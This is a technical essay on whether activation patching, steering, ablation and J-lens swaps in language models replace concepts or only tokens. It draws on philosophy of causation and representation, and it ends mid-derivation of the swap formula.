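# Do causal interventions on a language model's internals identify concepts or only tokens?

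## Replacing words in a prompt and activations inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to find the parts of a neural network that produce a given behaviour and to work out how they produce it. Much of its evidence comes from causal interventions, in which a researcher changes a language model's input, or some of the intermediate numbers the model computes, and observes the effect on the output.

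Suppose a model completes the prompt "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but completes it with "Beijing" after a researcher overwrites one of its internal vectors. The intervention may have replaced the model's concept of France with its concept of China, or it may have only replaced one word with another, or only made the word "Beijing" more likely. A concept here means content that stays the same across wordings and languages and that many computations in the model can use. To tell these possibilities apart, we need to know what a language model computes and exactly what each kind of intervention changes.

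### From text to scores over a vocabulary

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Different models split text differently, and the tokens may not match units of meaning. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Common words usually take one token, so we can treat "The capital of France is" in the running example as five tokens.

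The model assigns each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. In each layer, attention brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions in the text, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the vector at each position separately. Both components add their results to the existing vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream and its value at a given layer and position an activation. h(ℓ, p; x) denotes the activation at layer ℓ and position p when the model runs on prompt x. In the example, the vector at "France" can take in information from "The capital of" but not from "is". The model predicts the next token from the vector at "is", so information about France has to reach that position through attention.

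At the first layer the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the Claude models. After the last layer, a fixed unembedding matrix W turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

logits = W · norm(h(last layer, p; x))

Here norm is a rescaling step. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, and the model outputs "Paris" if that token has the highest probability. Many experiments track the logit difference between two candidate answers, for instance logit(Beijing) − logit(Paris), which is negative when "Paris" has the higher logit. Because logits are scores for tokens, the experimenter sees the result of any intervention inside the model as a shift in the scores of particular tokens.

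### The interventions

The simplest intervention changes only the prompt. In a prompt that asks for a country's capital, replacing "France" with "China" changes the answer from "Paris" to "Beijing". This shows only that the output depends on the input string. A lookup table that paired each string with a stored answer would behave the same way, as would a system with a rich concept of both countries.

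Activation patching goes inside. It copies an activation from one run of the model into another, and it takes three runs:

1. Run the source prompt, "The capital of China is", and store its activations.
2. Run the target prompt, "The capital of France is", and record its output scores.
3. Run the target prompt again, but at a chosen layer and position overwrite the activation with the stored one, and let the later layers compute as usual.

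The third step is the patch itself:

h(ℓ, p; France prompt) ← h(ℓ, p; China prompt)

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measure its effect with the logit difference LD, on a scale that the two unpatched runs fix:

effect = (LD patched − LD target) / (LD source − LD target)

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that the model now favours "Beijing" over "Paris" as strongly as if it had received the China prompt. Researchers usually repeat the patch at many layers and positions and plot the results. Before the first layer runs, the vector at "France" depends only on the token, so patching it is equivalent to editing the prompt. In the last layers, the same patch does little or nothing because attention has already carried the information the answer needs to the position of "is", and only a patch there still changes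 the answer. *Context Is King* (2026) copies one entity's residual stream over another's. In that experiment, the only thing patching adds to a prompt edit is the depth at which this information moves.

A patch can replace the full residual stream or only the output of one attention head (one of several units in a layer that compute attention), the output of one MLP, or a single neuron. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats many of these as special cases of replacing a subspace, meaning the activation's components along some set of directions. Path patching is a finer variant in which the change reaches only one chosen component downstream.

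A successful patch can also show two different things, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes. If overwriting the France activation destroys the answer "Paris", that activation was necessary for the answer. If the inserted activation produces "Beijing", it was sufficient for the new answer. Neither result implies the other. Suppose two attention heads each carry the country to the final position and either one is enough. Overwriting only one then leaves "Paris" in place, so neither head is necessary on its own. If the answer requires both heads, overwriting either one destroys "Paris", but inserting only one from the China run does not produce "Beijing".

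Steering adds a vector to the activation and leaves what is already there:

h ← h + α · v

The vector v sets the direction of steering, and the number α sets its strength. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, for example, Liu and Chen (2026) define v as the average activation over prompts of one class minus the average over prompts of another, and vary α between 0.1 and 5. In the running example, v would be the average over prompts about China minus the average over prompts about France. The formula doesn't limit α, so strong steering may produce a vector that no prompt would.

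Ablation removes an activation, or part of one, to see what the model can no longer do. The experimenter sets the activation to zero, replaces it with its average over a dataset, or subtracts only its component along one direction. Heimersheim and Nanda regard the average as slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Ablation tends to understate the importance of what it removes, because later components sometimes compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documented this self-repair, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite its estimate that later components restore about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

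Finally, a swap removes one thing and writes in another in a single step. It needs two directions, say one for France and one for China, which form the columns of a matrix V. The experimenter computes the activation's coordinates along the two directions, c = V⁺h (V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which handles directions that are not at right angles), exchanges the two coordinates, and writes the result back:

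h ← h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ stands for the exchange. If the two directions are at right angles and of length one, and the activation has coordinate 6 along the France direction and 1 along the China direction, it leaves the operation with 1 and 6, and everything outside those two directions stays as it was. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies such a swap to "the capital of France is", along directions that belong to single tokens (J-lens vectors), and obtains China's capital, although over sixteen kinds of prompt the swap put the intended answer first in only 76 of 192 trials.

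### Total, direct and indirect effects

The difference between editing the prompt and patching an activation has an exact counterpart in the statistics of medical treatment. A drug may act on a disease directly, and it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, a mediator that also affects the disease. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies this analysis to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators.

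Their example concerns gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1 per cent and "she" about 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect of the edit is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

The same definitions fit the running example. Let y be the ratio of the probability of "Beijing" to that of "Paris", and let z be the activation of whichever component is under study. Write y(China, z from France) for the ratio when the prompt contains "China" but the experimenter holds z at the value it had under the France prompt. Then:

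- total effect = y(China, z from China) / y(France, z from France) − 1
- natural direct effect = y(China, z from France) / y(France, z from France) − 1
- natural indirect effect = y(France, z from China) / y(France, z from France) − 1

Activation patching measures the natural indirect effect because it leaves "France" in the prompt and changes only z. A prompt edit gives only the total effect, because every activation downstream of the edited word can change too. No number of edits to this one word would distinguish two models with the same total effect, even though one could store "capital of France" and "capital of China" as separate phrases while the other looks up the capital of whatever country it has identified.

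*Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) defines direct and indirect effects that sum exactly to the total effect, using differences instead of ratios. Here 0 and 1 stand for the original and edited inputs, and M for the mediator's value under each. The total effect, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), is the sum of a direct effect, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)), and an indirect effect, Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), because the Y(0, M(1)) terms cancel. This direct effect holds the mediator at its new value, whereas the natural direct effect holds it at its old value. With the natural direct effect, the sum can differ from the total whenever the mediator's influence depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find the sum close to the total in their data, because the system is so non-linear. More recent work cited by Liu and Chen shows that patching estimates do contain interactions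 between the mediator and the rest of the network, and that these grow with the distance between the original and the inserted activation. The size of a patching effect therefore reflects both the component and the run it is patched into.

The choice of mediator matters as much. Suppose the experimenter patches the whole residual stream of one layer, at all positions. The later layers have no other input, so the model must continue exactly as if it had received the China prompt. The indirect effect then equals the total effect for every layer and every model, so the experiment only repeats the prompt edit with more work.

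*The Hydra Effect* applies the same terms to interventions inside the network. The direct effect of changing a component is the part that goes straight to the output, and the indirect effect is the part that passes through later components. A vector that only raises the score of "Beijing" therefore acts directly, while one that later layers use to derive the capital acts indirectly.

### What else changes when a word changes

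A prompt edit also changes more than the intended concept. Replacing "France" with "China" changes the country, but also the token, its frequency in the training text, and the words that tend to occur near it. Replacing "France" with "Burkina Faso" would probably change the number of tokens too, which would shift the position of every later token, so the two runs would no longer line up for patching. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call every such edit a compound treatment, a term from epidemiology, because it combines the variable of interest with the particular text that expresses it.

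They also show how badly this can mislead. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of cases. When they only paraphrased one sentence of each question, it changed its answer in 14.1 per cent, a statistically indistinguishable rate. The first result alone looks like evidence of gender bias, but gender may have had little to do with it, because the model was sensitive to a change in the text itself.

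They propose a matched baseline, in which a language model paraphrases the original prompt, changing about the same fraction of tokens as the targeted edit (within half a percentage point where possible). They then test whether the targeted edit has a larger effect than the paraphrase. When they reanalysed an earlier study of how patient demographics and writing style affect medical models, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The same procedure still detected a clear gender bias in how models classify occupations from short biographies, so the baseline does not remove every effect.

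General sensitivity is less of a problem for the France example than for the medical one. No paraphrase of "The capital of France is" should make the model answer "Beijing", and predicting one particular new answer is a harder test than counting any change. The problem is worst when there are only a few possible answers, or when the experiment measures a small shift in probability.

Matched replacements can also test the parts of a single word. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, did this with drug names, whose endings often indicate the class of drug. Starting from "ampicillin", they built "dimicillin", which has an invented stem and the real ending, and "dimiglimto", in which both parts are invented. They matched the invented parts to the real ones in length. They estimated how much each part contributed by comparing the model's confidence in the correct definition across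 such variants, including names with a real stem and an invented ending. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on multiple-choice questions about 653 real drugs, the ending was the main source of the answer for 206 drugs and the complete name for 157. For 250, the model did not reliably distinguish the real name from an invented one. When one drug name replaces another in a prompt, the answer may therefore change because of a few letters at the end of the word.

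Patching experiments did not always use matched replacements either. Early researchers often produced the second run by adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, so they didn't have to find a suitable second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods. In GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the subject of a factual prompt produced a marked peak in the importance of the MLPs around layer 16. When they replaced the tokens instead, the peak hardly stood out, and the peak with noise was two to five times as high.

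Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that noise not only deletes information but also puts the model in a state that ordinary text does not produce. They tested it on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Certain attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output, and on ordinary prompts they give that name 0.58 of their attention on average. When a valid name replaced the second "John", these heads behaved normally and attended to the other name. When noise replaced it, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. In some arithmetic tasks, token replacement gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda do not call the results from noise illusory, but they recommend token replacement wherever a comparable token exists.

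Researchers have largely followed them. Heimersheim and Nanda reported in 2024 that noise corruption had been little used in recent work, and experiments from 2026 typically use pairs of well-formed prompts that differ in one respect. Random vectors are still used, but now as a control.

### What copying a whole activation leaves open

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, compared a patch with a random vector, again using sentences in which one name occurs twice. They replaced the residual stream at the second occurrence of the repeated name with the one from a prompt that had a different name in that position. In a fully trained model, Pythia 160M, the logit difference in favour of the correct answer fell from 3.790 to −0.333. With a random vector of the same length in place of the patch, it fell to −0.336. An early checkpoint of the same model, which still preferred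 the wrong name, improved by almost the same amount under both replacements. Changing the activation at that position affected the answer, but it made almost no difference whether the replacement came from another prompt or was random.

A patch from the China prompt into the France prompt could also erase the country without supplying another, and the usual score would partly hide this. Suppose the logit difference between "Beijing" and "Paris" is −8 on the France prompt and +8 on the China prompt. A patch that only erased the country might bring the difference to about zero, giving a normalised effect of about 0.5. There is reason to think the inserted vector carried something about China only if "Beijing" becomes the top prediction and a random vector doesn't produce the same result.

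Even then, it remains unclear what the activation carried, because one activation holds many things at once. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) model an activation as a sum of pairs, each binding a content to a role. For the sentence "the actor will see the chef", the pairs are actor as subject, see as verb and chef as object. Sums of this kind account for more than 60 per cent of the variation in the vector at the full stop in each of the three language models they tested. A patch at the full stop from a sentence with a different subject and object would transfer both the new subject and the new object.

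The choice of prompts partly narrows this down, because a patch can reveal only what differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that deal with the person but misses those that deal with political leaders in general. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) states that the second prompt "essentially defines the task". But "France" and "China" differ in many ways. By the middle layers, the vector at the country's position may contain the token's identity, the continent, the language spoken there and perhaps already the capital, and a full patch replaces all of it. The model would output "Beijing" if the later layers used the country to look up a capital, but also if they used only the token or if the copied vector already contained the word "Beijing". To find out which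 part matters, an experimenter has to change one part while holding the others fixed, and specify beforehand what that part is supposed to represent.

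## What it would take for a concept, and not a word, to be replaced

To say what a part of an activation represents, an experimenter has to distinguish the token, the word form (the written string, whatever it means), the word sense (one of the form's meanings) and the concept, which has to stay the same across wordings and uses. "France" is a single form, probably a single token, and nearly always means the same country, so a successful swap on it could have acted on any of the four. Words that let the experimenter tell the four apart are more useful.

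The word "bank" has two unrelated senses, the side of a river and a place that lends money. A direction that belongs to the token "bank" could represent either sense, both, or only the spelling. The concept of a black hole takes two words, and neither expresses it alone, so a method with one direction per token has no single direction for it. English "spider" and French "araignée" are different strings with the same meaning.

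The names "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" are a harder case because they refer to the same man, yet a reader can learn that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without learning that Samuel Clemens did. Philosophers since Gottlob Frege have used such pairs to distinguish what a name refers to from how the name presents it. The two names express one concept if concepts are defined by what they refer to, but may express two if concepts are defined by what someone can infer from each name. A language model could likewise complete sentences about Twain's novels correctly but fail when the same sentences use "Clemens".

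Interpretability researchers often use "concept" more loosely than this. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) uses the term for any human-understandable pattern that a model has learned to represent, from words that start with "anti-" to the names of capital cities. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept as a discrete hidden variable behind the text, such as tense, plurality, sentiment or syntactic role. By the survey's definition, an intervention that affected only words beginning with "anti-" would change a concept, even though that concept depends entirely on spelling. In a public summary of its research on J-lens vectors, Anthropic writes that each of the patterns it found "is linked to a particular word". The claim that such a pattern also carries a concept in the stricter sense needs separate evidence.

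### Changing one thing at a time

Philosophers of causation have worked out in some detail what an experiment must hold fixed. On the interventionist account, which James Woodward developed, X causes Y if Y would change under a "surgical" change to X, one that can affect Y only by way of X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out four conditions that Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock placed on such an intervention. Let X be the country that the model has identified, Y its answer, and I the patch or swap. Then:

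- M1: I is the only cause of X, so X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- M2: I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M3: I does not itself result from anything that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M4: I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

Overwriting an activation satisfies M1 at that layer and position, but "France" is still in the prompt, and later layers may recover the country from elsewhere. Steering does not satisfy M1 because it adds to what the earlier layers computed instead of replacing it.

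The encyclopedia illustrates M2 with a placebo. Giving patients a useless drug changes the outcome because receiving treatment itself helps them recover. A vector that directly raises the score of "Beijing" would act like a placebo, because it would change the answer without involving the country. An experimenter would violate M3 by inserting the China vector only into prompts that already mention Asia, because that mention could also affect the answer.

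M4 is the hardest to satisfy, because one activation carries many properties. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines an experiment on the sentence "The man with the children [MASK] at us", in which a model should prefer "waves" to "wave". A researcher removes the model's information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. But the same change may have scrambled its information about which noun is the subject, and that could explain the result equally well. The experiment therefore wouldn't show that the model used grammatical number.

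Even a perfect intervention leaves one ambiguity that M4 can't remove. A concept inside a model exists only as some pattern of numbers, and a researcher can change it only by inserting a particular pattern, usually taken from a particular wording. The concept and the wording are general and specific descriptions of the same change, not separate causes, so the researcher can't change one while holding the other fixed.

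In the encyclopedia's numerical example, Y equals 3 only when X equals 1.5. X lying between 1 and 3 therefore does not cause Y to equal 3, even when X is 1.5 and Y is 3, because the other values in that range do not have this effect. A claim about a concept also covers a range, in this case a range of wordings. The range for China includes "China", "Chine" and "the country where the Great Wall stands", so a swap that succeeds with one wording has tested only one value in the range.

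### Red and scarlet

Stephen Yablo's principle of proportionality addresses the choice between a general and a specific cause. Woodward retells the standard example in *Proportionality* (2021). Sophie, a pigeon, has learned to peck only at red targets, and she pecks at a scarlet one. We could say she pecked because it was red or because it was scarlet. Both explanations are accurate, but "scarlet" leaves out that she would have pecked at any other shade of red. "Because it had some colour" is too general, since she would not have pecked at a blue target.

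Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, makes the idea precise using screening off. One candidate cause x screens off another, y, from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. A proportional cause screens off its more specific versions, and none of its more general versions screens it off. Redness screens off scarletness because a red target of another shade would also have made Sophie peck. If she had learned to peck only at scarlet, redness would not screen off scarletness, and scarletness would be the better-fitting cause.

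In a language model, a concept corresponds to red, and its wordings correspond to the shades. An experimenter inserts the activation from each wording in turn and checks whether the effect follows. If it follows for every wording of the concept but not for wordings of other concepts, the concept is the better-fitting cause. If it follows for only one wording, the word is the better-fitting cause.

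Suppose a prompt asks how many legs an ant has, and the experimenter replaces the activation at "ant" with one from another prompt. The result could take several forms:

| Sources that change the answer to "8" | Best-fitting cause |
|---|---|
| only the English word "spider" | the word "spider" |
| "spider", "araignée" and "the animal that spins webs" | the concept of a spider |
| all of these, and "scorpion" and "tick" | the property of having eight legs |

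Scorpions and ticks have eight legs too, so a model with a good concept of spiders should give the last of these results. A question about legs therefore cannot show that the content was *spider*. The experimenter also needs questions whose answers differ for spiders and scorpions, such as whether the animal spins webs.

The random vector that Dahiya and Blondin inserted corresponds to "some colour or other". It lowered the correct answer's score as much as the activation from another prompt did, so the disturbance itself best explains the drop.

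Woodward distinguishes two ways a causal claim can fail, which are not equally serious. It can assert a dependency that does not exist, or it can leave out one that does. If only the word "spider" works and a researcher reports that the concept has this effect, the report is false, because it implies that "araignée" would work too. A report that mentions only the word "spider" when every wording works is true but incomplete. The claim about the word is therefore safer until someone has tried other wordings.

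Philosophers disagree about how strictly to apply the principle. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober object that a cause need not be proportional to be real. Suppose Y is a function of X that equals 6 when X is either 3 or 22. It seems wrong to deny that X being 3 caused Y to be 6 merely because 22 would have done the same. Woodward agrees and treats proportionality as a virtue that causal claims have in degrees. According to the survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, few philosophers think a causal claim must be proportional to be true, and some wrongly attribute that view to Yablo. His formulation in *Superproportionality* reads like a requirement ("c causes e only if"), but the survey quotes another passage where he merely prefers the more proportional candidate in normal cases. The weaker reading is enough for interventions on language models, since the aim is to find the most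 accurate description of what changed.

A more practical problem arises when causes do not determine their effects. David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo point out in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* that Woodward offers much less guidance for these cases. Applied strictly, his proportionality criterion also counts against any coarse description that loses information about the effect. Suppose the activation from "spider" produces the intended answer in 95 per cent of trials and the one from "araignée" in 80 per cent. Knowing which word was used then improves the prediction a little, so a strict rule would never favour the concept. An experimenter has to decide beforehand how much the results can vary between words for a claim about the concept to stand.

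### Swap graphs

Proportionality also suggests a way to find out what a component represents without guessing in advance. If exchanging one input for another at a single component doesn't change the output, the two inputs may put the component into states that have the same effect on the rest of the model. A swap graph applies this test to every pair of inputs in a dataset, with each input drawn as a point. To test a pair x and y, the experimenter runs the model on x but gives the chosen component the activation it would have had on y, and connects the two points if the model's probabilities for the next token barely change. Clusters of connected points then indicate which differences between inputs have little effect on the output through that component.

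For example, suppose a small program takes two numbers, a and b, and one of its components computes the last digit of b. Swapping b = 30 for b = 110 at that component changes nothing, but swapping it for b = 11 may change the output. The inputs therefore cluster by the last digit of b, and an observer could infer what the component does without seeing the program.

In GPT-2 small, the method gave clear results on sentences like the one about John and Mary, in which one of two names occurs twice. For one attention head that copies names, the clusters matched the name that should come next. For another head, the clusters matched the gender of the repeated name, a pattern the experimenter had not been looking for.

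For the spider example, the dataset would contain sentences with "spider", "ant" and their French equivalents, "araignée" and "fourmi". If "spider" clusters with "araignée" and "ant" with "fourmi", the component distinguishes the animals regardless of wording. If the English words form one cluster and the French words another, it encodes the language. If no word can replace any other, it depends on the word form or on something equally specific.

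Clusters may not show what a component stores if different stored values lead to the same output. Suppose a component stores a + b but the program outputs only whether the sum is odd or even. Swapping a sum of 3 for a sum of 5 then leaves the output unchanged, even though the component stores different values for them. Similarly, if a program multiplies a by b and a is 0, changing b has no effect on the output. The method is more reliable when the experimenter compares the full set of output probabilities and when the candidate variable has only a few possible values. In larger models, most swap graphs did not divide into clean clusters, possibly because a single component does several jobs at once.

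### Information, use and error

A component may respond differently to two inputs without representing anything about them. *Use and usability* (2026) compares such cases to green leaves, which carry information about past sunlight although nobody would say a leaf represents it in any rich sense. Correlation also doesn't settle what an internal state represents, because a state usually correlates with many things at once. Nor does it allow for mistakes, since a state that merely correlates with spiders cannot be wrong about them.

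Harding proposes three tests that meet these objections, as building blocks of a theory of representation and not as a complete definition. A set of activations h represents a property Z, such as which animal a text is about, if h carries information about Z, the model uses that information to perform a task, and h could in principle misrepresent Z.

The test for information uses a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict Z from the activations h. The mutual information between Z and h is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. The probe's expected loss on new inputs cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so the activations must contain at least H(Z) minus that loss in information about Z. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) stresses that this result shows only that a property is present, not that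 the network uses it.

To test use, Harding requires an intervention a that makes the information less available while leaving the rest of the activation as it was. With g_Z for any plausible probe of Z, and g_Y for any plausible probe of another property Y, the two conditions are:

- H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h)), so the probes become less certain about Z
- KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0, so their predictions about Y hardly change

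KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The second condition is a version of M4 that researchers can check, but only for the properties they think to include.

After the intervention, the model's performance must get worse in the way the hypothesis predicts. If a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent, and removing the information about grammatical number leaves each at 50 per cent, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the intervention changed something other than what the hypothesis predicted.

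To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter looks at the model's failures. Harding's example is a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, perhaps because it has classified "waltzes" as a verb. If an intervention changes only that classification to noun and the model then becomes more confident that the sentence is grammatical, the activation had misrepresented the word. Similarly, if a model answers "6" when a text describes a spider, and inserting the spider content corrects the answer to "8", the correction provides evidence that disrupting correct answers cannot.

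*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes two parts of Harding's proposal. It omits the misrepresentation test, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects that Harding ties representation to one task at a time, which makes the claims less general. The second objection matters more for concepts, since content that serves only one task would not meet the definition of a concept.

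Harding's framework also explains why patching from another prompt is weaker evidence than it seems. Such a patch changes Z alone only if the two prompts differ in nothing else, the source activation represents Z correctly, and it represents every other property just as the original did. Even well-matched prompts don't guarantee the last two conditions. Harding accepts that when two properties always occur together, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. A word and its concept always occur together in an experiment that uses only one wording.

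### The inference in four premises

With these criteria, we can state the argument from a successful swap to a replaced concept in full:

1. The effect is not just a push toward the output word.
2. The effect reaches many uses of the content.
3. The effect survives changes of form.
4. The intervention acts on something the model normally uses.

Conclusion: the intervention replaced a concept.

Each premise rules out an explanation that the other three could allow. The first is needed because a vector could raise the scores of several related words at once. A vector that raised only "Beijing" would fail on questions about China's language or currency, but one that raised "Beijing", "Chinese", "yuan" and "Asia" together could pass. On a question about currency, "yuan" would get the highest score because it is the only one of the four that fits the sentence. Such a vector could pass on a wide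 range of questions even though no later layer used it to work out the answer, and it would violate M2 on every one of them.

If the second premise fails, the swap may have replaced something much narrower than a country. A model could store the content "capital of China" separately from everything else about China and use it in every language. Changing it would affect only answers about capitals, whatever the wording. A researcher who tests only capitals assumes that the measured behaviour reflects the causal property of interest, which *Position* (2026) calls "metric sufficiency" in its audit of interpretability papers.

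The third is the premise that Sophie illustrates. A model might reach many of its facts about China only through the English string "China". Replacing that string's activation would change the model's answers about the capital, the currency and the language, but not its answers to prompts that used "Chine" or described the country instead. The swap would then have changed a word and its associations.

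The fourth premise is that the model was already using the content that the vector replaced. An inserted vector may produce the right answers in every language because it activates a pathway that is normally dormant, and *Position* lists the absence of such pathways among the assumptions that patching studies need. The vector would then work like a concept of China, but the model would not have been using the corresponding part of its activation for France. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore calls what patching finds only a control handle. To show that the model needed the original content, researchers would have to run a separate ablation on the same input.

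The fourth premise is even harder to establish because a patching effect also depends on interactions with the rest of the network. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) argues that no choice of estimator or unit of analysis removes these interactions without failing in some other way, and that researchers should use them as a diagnostic.

Each premise can be partly true of a model. A swap can work for four out of five kinds of question, or in French and German but not in Japanese, and the conclusion is then correspondingly weaker.

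### Whether uses are enough

Some philosophers would say that if the four premises are true, there is nothing further to discover. According to conceptual role semantics, the content of an internal state depends on its functional role, that is, on what produces it and what the system does with it. Harding notes that Piantadosi and Hill, and separately Pavlick, have proposed this as a natural account of meaning in language models. On this view, a model has the concept of a spider if its state plays the right role across questions and languages, just as a chess piece is a bishop if it moves as a bishop in every game.

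Others hold that a concept must also refer to something in the world. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) requires a system's operations to be sensitive to what a state is about, not just to its position among other states in a space that reflects how words are distributed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that language models acquire their representations by predicting text, not through the embodied action, social participation or truth-seeking inquiry that determine meaning on externalist theories.

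Swap experiments cannot settle this disagreement. Hilary Putnam imagined a duplicate of a person on a planet where a different liquid, which Yablo calls "twater", plays the role of water. The person wants water and the duplicate wants twater, but both reach for the glass in the same way. Similarly, two models could have identical weights even though one was trained on text about Paris and the other on identical text about a different city on another planet. Every patch, ablation and swap would give the same result in both, so no intervention on their activations could reveal which city either model refers to.

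Yablo denies that this makes reference causally irrelevant. He writes that he gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris. There are too many ways of thinking of oneself as being in Paris to list in purely internal terms, and the city is what they have in common. The same applies to W(c), the set of wordings that an experimenter tests. "Paris", "the French capital" and "the city where the Louvre is" belong together because they all refer to one place.

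Even those who require reference disagree about whether language models achieve it. Harding cites Mollo and Millière, who argue that the later stages of training can give models tasks that involve the world, and Mandelkern and Linzen, who argue that models can refer by belonging to the right kind of linguistic community. Harding leaves the question aside because we would still need tests to establish which features a given activation represents if a model can refer to the world, and some account of why explanations in terms of representation work if it cannot.

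The choice between these views does change the experiment, though, for Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens. If concepts depend on reference, both names belong in W(c), and a swap that works only for "Twain" fails the third premise. If they depend on use, and the model draws different conclusions from the two names, the same swap may have completely replaced one of two concepts. The experimenter has to decide which wordings count as equivalent before running the test, because that can't be determined from the results.

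## Whether a swap changes an intermediate concept or only the coming answer

The first two premises are that a swap does more than push the model toward an output word, and that it affects many uses of the content. Many of the experiments that bear on them come from Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues. How far the experiments support either premise depends on what the swapped vectors are.

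### A direction for each token

The derivation begins with a change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. Later layers carry the change forward, so the final vector shifts at position t and at every later position t′. If the change is small enough, the shift is approximately the change multiplied by a matrix called the Jacobian, ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t). The entry in row i and column j is how far the i-th number of the final vector moves per unit of change in the j-th number of the earlier one.

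A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes what an activation generally leads the model to say with what that prompt happens to do with it. Gurnee and colleagues keep the general part by averaging over positions and over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), over all texts and all t′ ≥ t

The unembedding matrix W turns final vectors into token scores, so the product W · J_ℓ turns a small change at layer ℓ into the average change in every token's score. This product has one row per token, and that row is the token's J-lens vector v (the J stands for Jacobian). The lens scores a token on an activation h by taking the inner product v · h, apart from a rescaling step. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of tokens.

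The vector for "spider" is therefore the direction that, on average, most raises the score of the token "spider", now or later in the text. Because this definition depends only on the token's score, a direction could satisfy it by representing the concept of a spider, a plan to write the word, or a topic in which the word often comes up.

Mathematical work on the lens does not resolve the ambiguity. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), averaging over positions selects effects that persist through a text, and tests on open models confirm that the lens finds slow features tied to the output better than other linear methods do. Both a concept under discussion and a recurring word are slow in this sense. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) splits the lens's output into predictions about the next few tokens and sparser predictions of concepts.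 The modified lens was much better at finding the correct intermediate concepts, which suggests that the ordinary one mixes the two. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the lens as working mainly at the token level, although its vectors, unlike those of older lenses, are useful for steering.

The definition alone therefore can't show that a J-lens vector carries a concept. Any evidence has to come from changing the activation along that vector and observing the effect.

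### The swap in numbers

J-lens vectors are generally not at right angles to each other, and the swap has to allow for the overlap. Suppose that the residual stream has only three dimensions, and that

v_spider = (1, 0, 0), v_ant = (0.6, 0.8, 0), h = (5.6, 0.8, 2)

The inner products of h with the two vectors are 5.6 and 4.0, so "ant" seems to be nearly as active as "spider". Most of the 4.0 comes from the overlap, however. The pseudoinverse finds the amounts of each vector that rebuild the activation:

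h = 5 · v_spider + 1 · v_ant + (0, 0, 2)

The coordinates are 5 and 1. Exchanging them gives

h patched = 1 · v_spider + 5 · v_ant + (0, 0, 2) = (4, 4, 2)

and the inner products are now 4.0 for "spider" and 5.6 for "ant". If the experimenter had exchanged the inner products as though they were coordinates, the result would have been (4.96, 2.08, 2), in which "spider" still scores higher, at 4.96 to 4.64.

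For any two vectors, the swap formula simplifies to

h patched = h + (c_source − c_target) · (v_target − v_source)

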